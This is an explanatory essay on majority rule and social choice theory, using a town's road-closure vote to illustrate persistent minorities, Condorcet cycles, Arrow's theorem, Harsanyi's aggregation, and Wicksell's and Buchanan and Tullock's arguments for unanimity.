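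The two sides also disagree about which minorities deserve help. Abizadeh doesn't want to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks for being unpopular, so he defines persistent minorities by their place in a social structure, such as their language, race or class. Ingham and Kolodny reply that if being outnumbered deprives people of power, it deprives Bolsheviks too. The distinction is easier to make if the complaint is about oppression, since nobody oppresses Bolsheviks just by voting for other parties.

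Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, thinks that under certain conditions more majority voting can solve the problem. People have many identities. A member of a linguistic minority may also be a tenant, a cyclist and a parent. He argues that if a country holds frequent referendums on separate questions, nobody will lose every time, whereas people who can vote only for representatives may. This should help where people divide differently on different questions, but it can't do much for a group that loses on the question that matters most to it.

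### Losing most votes without a fixed majority

A majority of voters can lose on most questions even if no bloc exists. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed this out in 1976. Take five voters and three proposals:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Times on the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Voter B | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Voter C | no | no | yes | 2 |
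| Voter D | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Voter E | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Result | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 | |

Every proposal passes, yet A, B and C each lose on two of the three. If the proposals matter equally to them, these three voters would rather reject the whole package, and would defeat it 3 to 2 in a single vote. Majority rule has satisfied a majority on each proposal while leaving a majority dissatisfied with the package as a whole.

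This happens because the losses are spread over many people, while the victories are concentrated on D and E. The paradox requires fairly close votes. For more than half the voters to lose on more than half the proposals, more than a quarter of all votes cast must be on losing sides. The mathematician Carl Wagner showed in 1983 that the paradox therefore can't occur if the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the voters. In this example, they average only 60%.

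The paradox is a problem for the claim that a town's decisions, taken together, give most people what they want. The 51 people who voted to close the road spoke for themselves on that question, but there may be no majority that supports the year's decisions as a set.

### Whether losers accept the result

Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory (1997) compared voters on the winning and losing sides in surveys from eleven European democracies. People who had voted for a governing party were more satisfied with the way democracy worked than people who had voted for the opposition. The gap was smaller in countries whose institutions spread power among several parties, though other differences between the countries may explain this. A dissatisfied voter may still accept that she lost fairly.

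In November 2020, after Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,818 American adults. 94% of Biden's voters thought the election had been run well, but only 21% of Trump's did. After Trump won in 2024, 93% of his voters and 84% of Kamala Harris's thought so. The way Americans ran elections hadn't changed enough to explain these swings. In 2020 Trump told his supporters that the election had been stolen, while in 2024 Harris conceded the day after the vote. Losers' acceptance seems to depend heavily on what their own leaders tell them, so it is poor evidence of whether the majority spoke for them.

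Those losers could also hope to win in four years. In Northern Ireland, which had its own parliament from 1921 to 1972, Catholics made up about a third of the population, and most of them wanted a united Ireland. Most of the Protestant majority wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, and the Ulster Unionist Party won every general election to that parliament. Historians usually cite only one nationalist bill that became law in that period, a 1931 act to protect wild birds.

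In 1968 the political scientist Richard Rose had interviewers question 1,291 people in Northern Ireland. About two-thirds of Protestants approved of its constitution. Among Catholics, who had been outvoted for nearly fifty years, about a third approved, about a third disapproved, and the rest had no clear opinion.

Majority rule wasn't to blame for all of this. In Londonderry, an official inquiry under Lord Cameron found 14,429 Catholic voters and 8,781 others, but the council had twelve Unionists and eight non-Unionists because the boundaries packed some 10,000 of the Catholics into one ward. Catholics were the majority in the city, and counting all the votes together would have helped them. It couldn't help them on the question of the border. In a 1973 referendum, 591,820 people voted to stay in the United Kingdom and 6,463 to join the Republic of Ireland, after nationalist parties had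 told their supporters to boycott the vote. Stojanović's frequent referendums might have let some Catholics win on schools or roads, but nationalists would still have lost on which state they lived in.

### Someone has to decide

Majoritarians answer that protecting the 49 means overruling the 51. If the town required 60 votes to close a road, the shopkeeper and her 48 allies would get their way, and the 51 would go on living with traffic they had voted to stop. Simmel, who doubted that majorities have special insight, agreed. He wrote that a rule of unanimity saves the minority from the majority but lets the minority do violence to the majority. Until 1592 a single member could block any decision of the parliament of Aragon, the Cortes, and this veto was especially useful to the Spanish kings when they wanted to suppress the Cortes.

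Dahl had taken the intensity problem very seriously, which gives weight to his later verdict, quoted in *Senate Countermajoritarianism*, that unequal representation in the United States Senate is a "profound violation of the democratic idea of political equality". In *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt separate restraints on majorities that democracy needs from restraints that undermine it. The American Bill of Rights protects individuals, while the Senate's filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills, protects that minority's interests, though arguably not its rights. Their reply to a critic, *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026), accepts that democracy needs some restraints but opposes rules that regularly let a partisan minority thwart or rule over the majority.

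This is a strong reply to anyone who would hand the decision to the 49. They want the road kept open, so a rule that lets them block the closure makes them the winners. The reply is weaker against limits on what a majority can do to the people it outvotes. A rule that stops the majority from taking away the shopkeeper's vote doesn't let her decide anything for the parent.

It also can't show that the 51 speak for her. Even if every other rule would have overruled more people, as Kelsen argued, majority rule still overruled her, and the closure is what the other side wanted.

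Some decisions don't need a single winner. Guinier describes her four-year-old son looking at a children's magazine that showed six children choosing a game. The four who wanted tag had their hands up, and the two who wanted hide-and-seek had theirs down. The question was which game they would play, and the expected answer was tag. Her son said they would play both, tag first and then hide-and-seek.

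## Whether a collective preference exists before a voting rule is chosen

Rousseau believed that citizens already share a will and that counting their votes reveals it. Buchanan and Tullock believed that only individuals choose, and that a group's decision is whatever the voting rule produces. These beliefs are hard to tell apart in a vote on two options, because almost everyone would agree on which option a 51 to 49 vote favors. With three options, people can know exactly how every resident of a town ranks them and still disagree about what the town prefers.

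### One electorate, three winners

Suppose a neighbouring town, also with 100 residents, is deciding what to do about its own main road. It could close the road to cars every day (A), keep it open every day (B), or close it only on Sundays (C). The residents rank the options like this:

| Residents | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A (closed) | C (Sundays) | B (open) |
| 35 | B (open) | C (Sundays) | A (closed) |
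| 25 | C (Sundays) | B (open) | A (closed) |

Under plurality rule, where the option with the most first choices wins, the town closes the road with 40 votes, although the other 60 residents like that option least. If the town instead holds a run-off between the two leading options, C drops out, its 25 supporters vote for B, and the road stays open by 60 votes to 40.

The town could also compare the options two at a time. C beats A by 60 to 40 and beats B by 65 to 35, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote. C also wins by the method of Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, in which an option earns a point for each option that a voter ranks below it. The Borda scores are:

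- A: 40 × 2 = 80
- B: 35 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 95
- C: 25 × 2 + 75 × 1 = 125

The numbers 40, 35 and 25 come from Mackie's *Democracy Defended*, but something similar happened in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009, when the city elected its mayor by instant run-off. This method eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating until someone has a majority. Todd and Volić (2026) report in *BallotRank* that the Republican Kurt Wright had the most first choices, the Progressive Bob Kiss won the run-off, and the Democrat Andy Montroll would have beaten every other candidate in a two-way vote.

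C looks like the obvious compromise for the town because nobody ranks it last, though only 25 people rank it first. McCune and Wilson (2026) point out in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* that, in a three-candidate contest, an instant run-off rejects the Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first choices. They doubt that voters would often tolerate a winner who had "the fewest votes".

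Statisticians face a milder version of this problem when someone asks for the typical income in a town. The average, median and most common incomes may all differ, and each is a fact about the town whether or not anyone calculates it. Likewise, it was true before any vote that A had the most first choices and that C would beat each rival. The town decides which of these facts to act on when it chooses a rule. Anyone who calls that fact the town's preference needs a reason for picking it over the others.

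The choice of rule often makes no difference. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, a 2022 study of data ranging from political elections to sports results, found that where a Condorcet winner existed, each of the rules it tested chose that option at least 88% of the time. When most reasonable rules agree, it is fairly safe to say what a group prefers without specifying a rule.

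### Majority cycles

Two-way votes don't always produce a winner. Suppose three council members have enough money for one project:

| | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | library | pool | park |
| Member 2 | pool | park | library |
| Member 3 | park | library | pool |

Members 1 and 3 prefer the library to the pool, members 1 and 2 prefer the pool to the park, and members 2 and 3 prefer the park to the library. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever project the council builds, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. Each member's ranking is consistent, as each judge's views were in the discursive dilemma. Borda's method doesn't settle the choice either, because all three projects score 3.

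The chair can now choose the winner by setting the order of the votes. If the council first compares the library with the pool, the library wins and then loses to the park. If it starts with the pool and the park, the final winner is the library. If it starts with the park and the library, the final winner is the pool.

Members can change the outcome by voting insincerely. Suppose the council compares the library with the pool first. Member 1 knows that the library would then lose to the park, her last choice, so she votes for the pool. The pool wins and then beats the park. Most members prefer the library to the pool, but someone who saw only the votes would conclude the opposite.

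### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without this trouble. He wanted the rule to produce a complete and consistent ranking: if it places A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it must place A at least as high as C. In the form in which economists now usually state the theorem, he imposed four further conditions:

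- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every preference profile.
- *The Pareto condition*: the group follows any preference that everyone shares.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each member ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one.

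Independence is probably the most disputed condition. Suppose 51 voters rank A > C > B, 35 rank B > C > A, and 14 rank C > B > A. The Borda scores are 114 for C, 102 for A and 84 for B, so C wins. If B drops out before the vote, A beats C by 51 to 49. B comes last, yet its presence changes which of the other two wins. Condorcet objected to Borda's method for this reason. Borda's defenders can answer that B's place on the ballots is useful information, because it shows that all 51 supporters of A find C tolerable, while the other 49 voters like A least.

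In real elections, voting rules break the condition to different degrees. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, removed one candidate at a time from the data for 1,070 Scottish local elections and measured how much the ranking of the others changed. In one ward of Renfrewshire in 2022, the average change was 7% of a complete reversal under Borda's method, 20% under plurality and 27% under the single transferable vote, the run-off method that Scotland uses to fill several seats at once. Across all the elections, Borda's method was most often the one that changed the ranking least.

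A common proof of Arrow's theorem works by finding sets of voters who can impose their preferences. A set of voters is *decisive* for the library over the pool if the group ranks the library above the pool whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other voters prefer. The Pareto condition makes the set of all voters decisive for every pair of options.

If a set of voters has power over one pair of options, it has power over every pair. Suppose a set gets its way on the library over the pool even when everyone outside the set prefers the pool. Suppose also that its members rank the library first, the pool second and the park last, while everyone else puts the pool first and ranks the other two in either order. The group then ranks the library above the pool, because the set gets its way, and the pool above the park, because everyone does. To be consistent, it must rank the library above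 the park. By independence, this result depends only on how voters rank the library against the park, and the people outside the set could have ranked those two either way. The set is therefore decisive for the library over the park too, and similar steps extend its power to every pair.

We can divide any decisive set with at least two members into Reds and Blues. Suppose the Reds have the same ranking as council member 1, the Blues the same as member 2, and everyone outside the set the same as member 3. All the Reds and Blues prefer the pool to the park, so the group does too. Only the Reds prefer the library to the park. If the group agrees with them, they have got their way against everyone else, so they are decisive by themselves. If it doesn't, it ranks the pool above the park and the park at least as high as the library, so it ranks the pool above the library. Only the Blues prefer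 the pool to the library, so they are then decisive by themselves.

Either way, a smaller set is now decisive. Repeating the division eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

The proof gives the Reds, the Blues and everyone else the three rankings that produced the council's cycle. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes work by D'Antoni, and later by Livson and Prokopenko, that derives Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of that cycle. Any rule that satisfies the other conditions and has no dictator must cycle on some profile.

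### What the theorem leaves standing

The economist Allan Feldman wrote in 1980 that Arrow's result casts doubt on all claims about a "general will" or a "will of the people". Mackie collected many such statements, some of which go much further than the theorem. Arrow proved that every rule without a dictator fails on some possible profile, but a town has only one profile at a time. In the town with the three road options, majorities prefer C to B, B to A, and C to A, so there is no cycle.

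The theorem also doesn't apply to votes on two options, where May showed that majority rule meets several reasonable conditions at once. And it doesn't mean that any real town has a dictator, because a town can give up one of the other conditions instead. Borda's method, for example, lets a losing option affect the ranking of the rest.

Arrow ruled out one way of thinking about a collective preference. He showed that comparing the options two at a time cannot always uncover a consistent group ranking, whatever the members think, unless that ranking is simply one member's own.

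### Riker and Mackie on the will of the people

William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, drew a stronger conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). By populism he meant the ideal that, in words quoted by Econlib's *What Is Populism?*, "what the people, as a corporate entity, want ought to be social policy". His case against it went roughly like this:

1. Reasonable rules can give different results from the same preferences, and the preferences don't show which rule is right.
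2. When majorities cycle, the result depends on who controls the agenda and who votes insincerely.
3. People who see only the result usually can't tell whether this has happened.
4. So nobody can show that a result is the will of the people, and the phrase has no meaning apart from the rule that produced the result.

Riker still wanted elections because they let voters remove officials, a more modest ideal that he called liberalism. Mackie replied that, on Riker's own assumptions, this ideal requires only that officials lose their jobs at random. This objection seems fair, since it is hard to see how an election could show what voters think of an official if it can't show what they think of a policy.

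Mackie had led a forestry workers' cooperative before he went to graduate school, and he thought Riker's models had nothing to do with the politics he had known. When he asked an acquaintance about the student movement for democracy in China, the man answered that Arrow and Riker had shown that democracy was meaningless, so China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. Mackie said the models were wrong, but he couldn't yet explain why.

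Mackie's main answer was that cycles are much rarer than Riker believed. Riker had argued, for example, that politicians helped bring about the American Civil War by using slavery to break up an existing majority. According to a summary by Cambridge University Press, Mackie examined every serious reported case of cycling, including this one, and found almost all of them mistaken. Ingham (2013) describes such challenges to Riker's facts as the main reply to him.

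The reply weakens steps 2 and 3, but step 1 doesn't depend on cycles. The town has no cycle, and its residents' rankings still support three different winners. Mackie pointed out that the Condorcet and Borda winners coincide in most practical circumstances, as they do here. Plurality rule ignores everything below a voter's first choice, so it sometimes chooses a different winner from methods that use the whole ranking. That is a good reason to take C more seriously than A, but it doesn't settle cases like the one with 51 supporters of A, where Condorcet's method and Borda's choose different winners.

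### How often majorities cycle

Ranked ballots let researchers look for cycles directly, without guessing what voters would have done in other contests. Todd and Volić report these counts:

| Elections | Number studied | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Total | 1,936 | 16 |

That is about 0.8% of the total, and some of the Scottish cases may be ties rather than cycles. Both American cases are cycles. In a 2021 election for the Minneapolis city council, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah won the seat in the instant run-off. In a 2022 election for the Oakland school board, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the seat, after officials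 had first declared Resnick the winner by mistake.

Opinion polls also suggest that cycles are rare. Barbaro and Kurella, in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, studied 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. Cycles would be much more common if people ranked three options at random. They would occur 5.6% of the time with three voters (12 of the 216 possible profiles) and close to 9% of the time with a very large number of voters.

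Cycles are more common outside politics. Todd and Volić also looked at 22,309 polls on a free website where anyone can set up a vote, and about 26% had no Condorcet winner. Many of these polls had few voters and many options, so ties probably explain much of that. The 2022 study included rankings of cities, and only 37% of those profiles had a Condorcet winner. In another 28%, some city tied at least one two-way vote but lost none. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city, which can happen only if there is a cycle.

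Mackie was therefore right about public elections, and Riker was wrong. But the evidence mostly concerns contests between candidates. There is much less evidence about councils and parliaments that vote on budgets or amend bills line by line, where Riker expected agenda control to matter a great deal.

### Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why cycles might be rare. When he began to study committees, he was surprised to find that only two people had worked out some of the basic logic before him, according to *Public Choice* (2024), a history of the field. They were Condorcet and Charles Dodgson, an Oxford logician better known as Lewis Carroll.

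Black's explanation requires the options to lie along a line. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be placed in one order, the same for everyone, so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The road options fit this pattern, with the road closed every day at one end, open every day at the other, and closed on Sundays in between, because nobody in the town prefers both extremes to Sunday closing.

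When the residents are lined up by their favourites, the first 40 want the road fully closed, the next 25 want it closed on Sundays, and the last 35 want it open. The two people in the middle, numbers 50 and 51, both favour Sunday closure. The 60 people from number 41 onwards prefer it to full closure, and the first 65 prefer it to an open road, so it wins both votes. The same reasoning works for any number of options on the line, so the favourite of the person in the middle can't lose to any of them. With an odd number of voters, this option is always a Condorcet winner, and the majorities form a consistent ranking of all the options.

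The three projects can't be arranged on a line that fits every council member's preferences. If they could, nobody would rank the middle project last, but each project is some member's last choice.

Political disagreements often fit a single left-to-right line closely enough for Black's result to be useful, but disagreements over dividing money do not. Suppose the council members represent districts called North, South and West, and they have £90,000 to share. North and South agree to take £45,000 each. West then offers South £60,000 and keeps £30,000, which both prefer. North offers West £55,000 and keeps £35,000, which is better for both. South can now go back to North with the original deal. Every division loses to another one, because some district always has money that the other two can take and share.

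### Buchanan's objection and Arrow's answer

Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, objected to how Arrow set up the problem. He argued that calling a group rational or irrational already treats it as a being that exists apart from its members. If only individuals have preferences, a cycle isn't a failure of anybody's reasoning. He and Tullock repeated the objection in a note to *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*.

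Buchanan also thought that cycles could be good for minorities. When North and South leave West with nothing, West can break up their alliance by offering one of them a better deal. No coalition wins permanently, so each has some reason to fear what the next one will do. The group can try a policy for a while and replace it with another when a new majority forms.

The case of persistent minorities strengthens this argument. A majority that always votes together never produces a cycle, because its ranking is also the group's ranking. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that the shifting alliances that make collective choices unstable also give losers a reason to stay in the system and try again.

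But shifting majorities protect people only if they can reopen the decision. West gains nothing from a new alliance next year if North and South have already spent the money. Whoever controls the agenda may also be able to stop the voting when the option they prefer is ahead.

Arrow answered Buchanan in the 1963 second edition of his book. He said he wanted collective choices to be consistent so that the result wouldn't depend on how the group reached it, and that he wasn't just transferring a standard for individuals to society. The council built a park because its chair put the library and the pool to the vote first. With a different voting order, the same members with the same preferences could have chosen the library or the pool. Arrow also worried about groups that do nothing because their members can't agree on what to do, even though hardly anyone wants to do nothing.

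This is a good answer, since member 1 can complain about the chair's power without believing that the council has a mind. But the answer may not require everything in Arrow's definition of rationality. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found that if a group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, and Arrow's other conditions hold, some set of people can impose whatever they all agree on. Each of them can also stop the group from ranking an option above one that he or she prefers. That set might be everyone, which is fairer than a dictatorship but leaves the group undecided whenever two members disagree.

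In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson read Arrow as showing that only a single will can guarantee rational social choices, and they think replacing many wills with one is incompatible with a free society. Anyone who agrees might reasonably prefer an occasional voting cycle.

### Adding up intensities

Arrow deliberately built his framework on rankings alone, which leaves out how strongly voters hold their preferences. Mackie quotes him as writing that "interpersonal comparison of utility has no meaning", and blames the theorem on this belief. The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a smaller change. As Sana and colleagues explain, his version of independence lets a group consider how many options a voter ranks between two others, as a rough sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. It helps single out Borda's method, which has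 also turned up in the training of AI systems.

The economist John Harsanyi went further in 1955. He considered preferences over lotteries as well as over certain outcomes, because the risks that people would accept show more than a ranking does. Someone who ranks A first, C second and B last might prefer C to a coin toss between A and B, or she might prefer the coin toss. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

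1. Each person's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility theory. That is, one can give every option a number for that person, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average.
2. Society's preferences over lotteries fit the theory too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them.

He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If u₁(x) is the utility of option x for person 1, and so on for n people, society's utility is

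W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The weights a₁ to aₙ are fixed numbers. If society also sides with anyone who has a preference that nobody else opposes, every weight can be positive.

The third assumption implies that society's utility depends only on the members' utilities. The other two imply that, for each member and for society, the utility of a coin toss between two options is halfway between the utilities of those options. Society's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because no other kind of function preserves averages in this way.

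To apply this to the town, let each resident's favourite have utility 1 and each resident's last choice have utility 0, and give everyone equal weight. Someone whose second choice has utility 0.5 would be indifferent between getting it for certain and tossing a coin between the other two. The best option then depends on how people feel about their second choices:

| Utility of second choices | A (closed) | B (open) | C (Sundays) |
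|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 40 | 47.5 | **62.5** |
| 0.1 for everyone | **40** | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 for the 25 who like Sundays best, 0.1 for the rest | 40 | **57.5** | 32.5 |

The sums in the top row are half the Borda scores, because Borda's method treats every second choice as halfway between best and worst. With other intensities, the same 100 rankings can give full closure or an open road the highest sum. The rankings alone therefore support three different answers. Harsanyi's method selects one, but it requires knowing how strongly each voter prefers one option to another, which ranked ballots don't record.

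It also needs weights, which the theorem doesn't supply. Setting everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0 treats the gap as equally important for each resident, even if closure would ruin one and merely annoy another. A person's choices between lotteries can't correct this, because multiplying all her utilities by ten would leave those choices unchanged. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person holds her preferences isn't enough to escape Arrow's theorem unless one can also compare that strength between people.

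Whether the sum is the group's own preference depends on what "society" means in the second assumption. If it means the town itself, Buchanan can object again, since the assumption requires a town to handle risk as a consistent person would. Harsanyi mostly meant people's ethical preferences, as distinct from their ordinary ones. People form these when they judge impartially, as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Consistency is much more natural to assume on this reading, because the preferences belong to a person, but the sum is then that person's moral judgement about the town rather than the town's own preference.

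Even an impartial person might reject the assumption. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond imagined two people with equal claims to a benefit, and a choice between giving it to one of them outright and tossing a coin to decide who gets it. If the two have equal weights and utilities, the weighted sum is the same either way, yet many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Harsanyi kept the assumption and accepted that the coin toss was no better.

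Pettit and List could say that a council which adopted a set of weights, and kept to them for years, had made the weighted sum its own aim. The aim would come from the council's decision and conduct, since Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which weights to adopt. Suppose that all second choices have utility 0.5. One impartial observer counts everyone equally, and another counts the 40 supporters of closure three times as heavily because they live on the road. The first observer's totals are 62.5 for Sundays and 40 for full closure. The second's are 102.5 for Sundays and 120 for full closure. The two observers could agree about every resident's preferences, including preferences over lotteries, and still disagree about what the town should do.

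## Rules that give the outvoted a veto or a share

If the same preferences can support several different decisions, the people who lose under majority rule can reasonably ask the town to use another rule. The shopkeeper might ask for a veto, or for a ballot that lets her show how much the road matters to her. Economists and constitution drafters have designed both kinds of rule, as well as others that give the losing side some seats on a council or some chance of winning.

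### Wicksell and the consent of taxpayers

In an 1896 essay, later published in English as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed giving taxpayers a veto over public spending. Nobody in a shop has to pay more for something than he thinks it is worth, and Wicksell wanted the same to hold for taxes. He called it "a blatant injustice" to make someone help pay for an activity that does nothing for his interests or even harms them, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017). On this view, a decision represents a person if he has agreed to it and to his share of the cost.

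Parliaments usually vote separately on what to spend and how to raise the money. Wicksell proposed that they vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agreed. He argued, in a passage quoted in *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023), that if a project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way of dividing the cost that makes it worthwhile for everyone. If nobody can find one, he reasoned, that is the only possible proof that the project isn't worth the sacrifice.

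Suppose closing the road is worth £30 to each of the 51 residents who want it closed, and costs each of the 49 others £20 in lost trade or longer drives. The barriers cost £146. A simple majority vote to close the road leaves the 49 worse off. Under Wicksell's procedure, the council could propose the closure together with a tax of £24 on each of the 51, which raises £1,224. That pays for the barriers and leaves £1,078, or £22 for each of the 49. Each of the 51 is then £6 better off and each of the 49 is £2 better off, so all 100 can vote yes. If the closure cost each of the 49 £40 instead, they would lose £1,960 in total while the 51 gained only £1,530, and no division of the costs could satisfy everyone.

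Wicksell thought governments would do more under this rule, because much of the opposition to useful projects would disappear once people knew they would never pay more than they had accepted. Blankart (1998), in *Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical?*, points out that Wicksell wanted to combine unanimity with votes for everyone and proportional representation, a radical proposal at the time because it would have shifted taxes from the poor to the rich.

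The procedure measures harm by the payment people would accept for it, and a poor resident may settle for much less than a rich one. Wicksell therefore held that taxation by consent is just only if property is justly distributed to begin with, and he favoured very heavy inheritance taxes. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, points out that these two demands conflict, because under a rule of unanimity the rich would veto the loss of their property.

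Wicksell also saw that a single opponent could block what nearly everyone wanted, or demand payment not to, so he was willing to accept very large majorities, such as three-quarters or seven-eighths. According to Filoso, sixteen American states now require more than a simple majority to raise taxes. Their rules apply to taxes but not to the spending, and they don't require a just starting point.

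### The cost of reaching agreement

James Buchanan translated part of Wicksell's essay into English, and he and Gordon Tullock turned Wicksell's compromise into a model in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of their book. In the model, a resident has to choose a voting rule before she knows what the town will vote on, and she considers two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the harm she expects from other people's actions. They fall as the number of votes needed for a decision rises, reaching zero at unanimity, because she can then block anything that would harm her. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of votes needed.

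The costs of bargaining rise most steeply near unanimity. If a decision needs only 30 of 100 votes, 29 supporters can replace one who makes unreasonable demands, but they can't replace anyone if it needs all 100. The package that closes the road leaves the residents with £404 of gains in total. The shopkeeper could refuse to vote for it unless she got nearly all of that, and so could each of the other 99. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group these costs might approach infinity, if one includes the value of the agreements people never reach.

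The resident adds the two costs together and picks the rule with the lowest total. To see how this works, suppose that a decision needs k of the 100 votes, and that her costs are

s(100 − k)²/100 + k²/200.

The first part is the external cost and the second the cost of deciding. The number s stands for how badly a decision could hurt her. Buchanan and Tullock drew curves without giving formulas, so these figures are only an illustration:

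| Votes needed | Minor matter (s = ¼) | Ordinary matter (s = 1) | Serious matter (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | **16.7** | 50.3 | 140.1 |
| 51 | 19.0 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| 67 | 25.2 | **33.3** | 55.1 |
| 86 | 37.5 | 38.9 | **42.9** |
| 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The best rule requires 33 votes for the minor matter, 67 for the ordinary one and 86 for the serious one. A simple majority would be best only if s were about 0.52. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that nothing in their analysis favours simple majority over other rules, and wrote that 51 per cent "would not seem to be much preferable to 49 per cent". Anyone who disagrees would have to show that one of the two curves bends sharply in the middle.

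There may well be such a bend, because if 33 votes are enough to close the road, another 33 are enough to reopen it the same evening, and the two groups could keep reversing each other indefinitely. Any rule that requires more than half the votes prevents this. The economist Dennis Mueller has used this point to explain why majority rule is so common. It is a good reason to require 51 votes rather than 33, but it doesn't help to choose between 51 and 67.

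Buchanan and Tullock treated unanimity as the ideal. In *The Rule of Unanimity* they described majority rule as one of many "practical expedients" that people accept because full agreement is so hard to reach. They expected people to agree unanimously on rules that require less than unanimity, accepting some losses in return for quicker decisions. But they expected people to insist on something close to a veto over decisions that could destroy much of the value of their property. Their example was American zoning law, under which changing the permitted use of one piece of land might need the agreement of nearly all the neighbouring owners.

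The model works only if the resident expects to win some votes and lose others. Buchanan and Tullock admitted that it has little relevance where lasting social, racial or religious divisions make it clear who will usually win. It is therefore least useful to persistent minorities, who can expect to lose most votes and who most need protection.

### Who benefits when nothing changes

If the shopkeeper vetoes closing the road, the parent has to go on living with the traffic. Buchanan and Tullock did count the harm from traffic as a reason to decide collectively, and the loss from failed agreements as a burden of deciding. But a unanimity rule requires the shopkeeper's consent to close the road and lets it stay open without the parent's.

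Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg, in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021), distinguish two complaints about the rule. The first is that it treats the options unequally, so it lacks the neutrality that May required. The second is that it treats people unequally, since anyone who likes the present arrangement can impose it on everyone else.

They reply on Buchanan's behalf that critics need some way to judge whether the present arrangement is legitimate. Buchanan doubted there was any standard except agreement, and he asked what right he or any other social scientist had to impose private values on others. But if agreement is the only standard, leaving the road open doesn't meet it either. His argument may be a reason not to close the road over the shopkeeper's objection, but it gives the parent no reason to think that the decision to leave it open represents her.

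Who pays also depends on the starting point. In the example, the 51 pay the 49 because the road starts open. If it started closed, the 49 would have to offer the 51 at least £1,530 to reopen it, which they wouldn't do because reopening is worth only £980 to them. The road ends up closed either way, but the shopkeeper receives £22 only if it starts open.

Douglas Rae, whose work on majority rule Taylor completed, thought the whole ideal was mistaken. He argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that no political system can give everybody a right of consent, and that people can't escape being vulnerable to one another's authority. The road is an example, since each of its two possible states has a resident who objects to it. The libertarian Murray Rothbard, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, made a related objection. If people assume that everybody agreed to the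 constitution, they can describe any later decision as in a sense unanimous, however many people it hurts. Robert Tollison, in his foreword to Buchanan and Tullock's book, called it shortsighted to say that their approach preserves the status quo. His reason, that the book inspired so much research on alternatives to majority rule, doesn't really answer the objection.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

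Rae placed Wicksell, Buchanan and Tullock in a tradition that also includes John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former US vice-president. In his reply, *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975), Tullock mentioned that he had never read a page of Calhoun.

Calhoun would have given the veto to groups instead of individuals. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, a year after his death, he argued that taxes and spending always divide a community into people who pay more than they receive and people who receive more than they pay. A majority can use its votes to stay in the second group. He called a majority of the whole population the *numerical majority*. He wanted laws to require a *concurrent majority*, the agreement of every major interest in the community, each deciding through its own majority or through a body that represents it.

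In this theory, a law represents a person if her group consented to it. If the town recognised shopkeepers as one of its major interests, a meeting of shopkeepers could stop the road closure, even if there were only five of them. A shopkeeper who wanted it would then lose to the other four.

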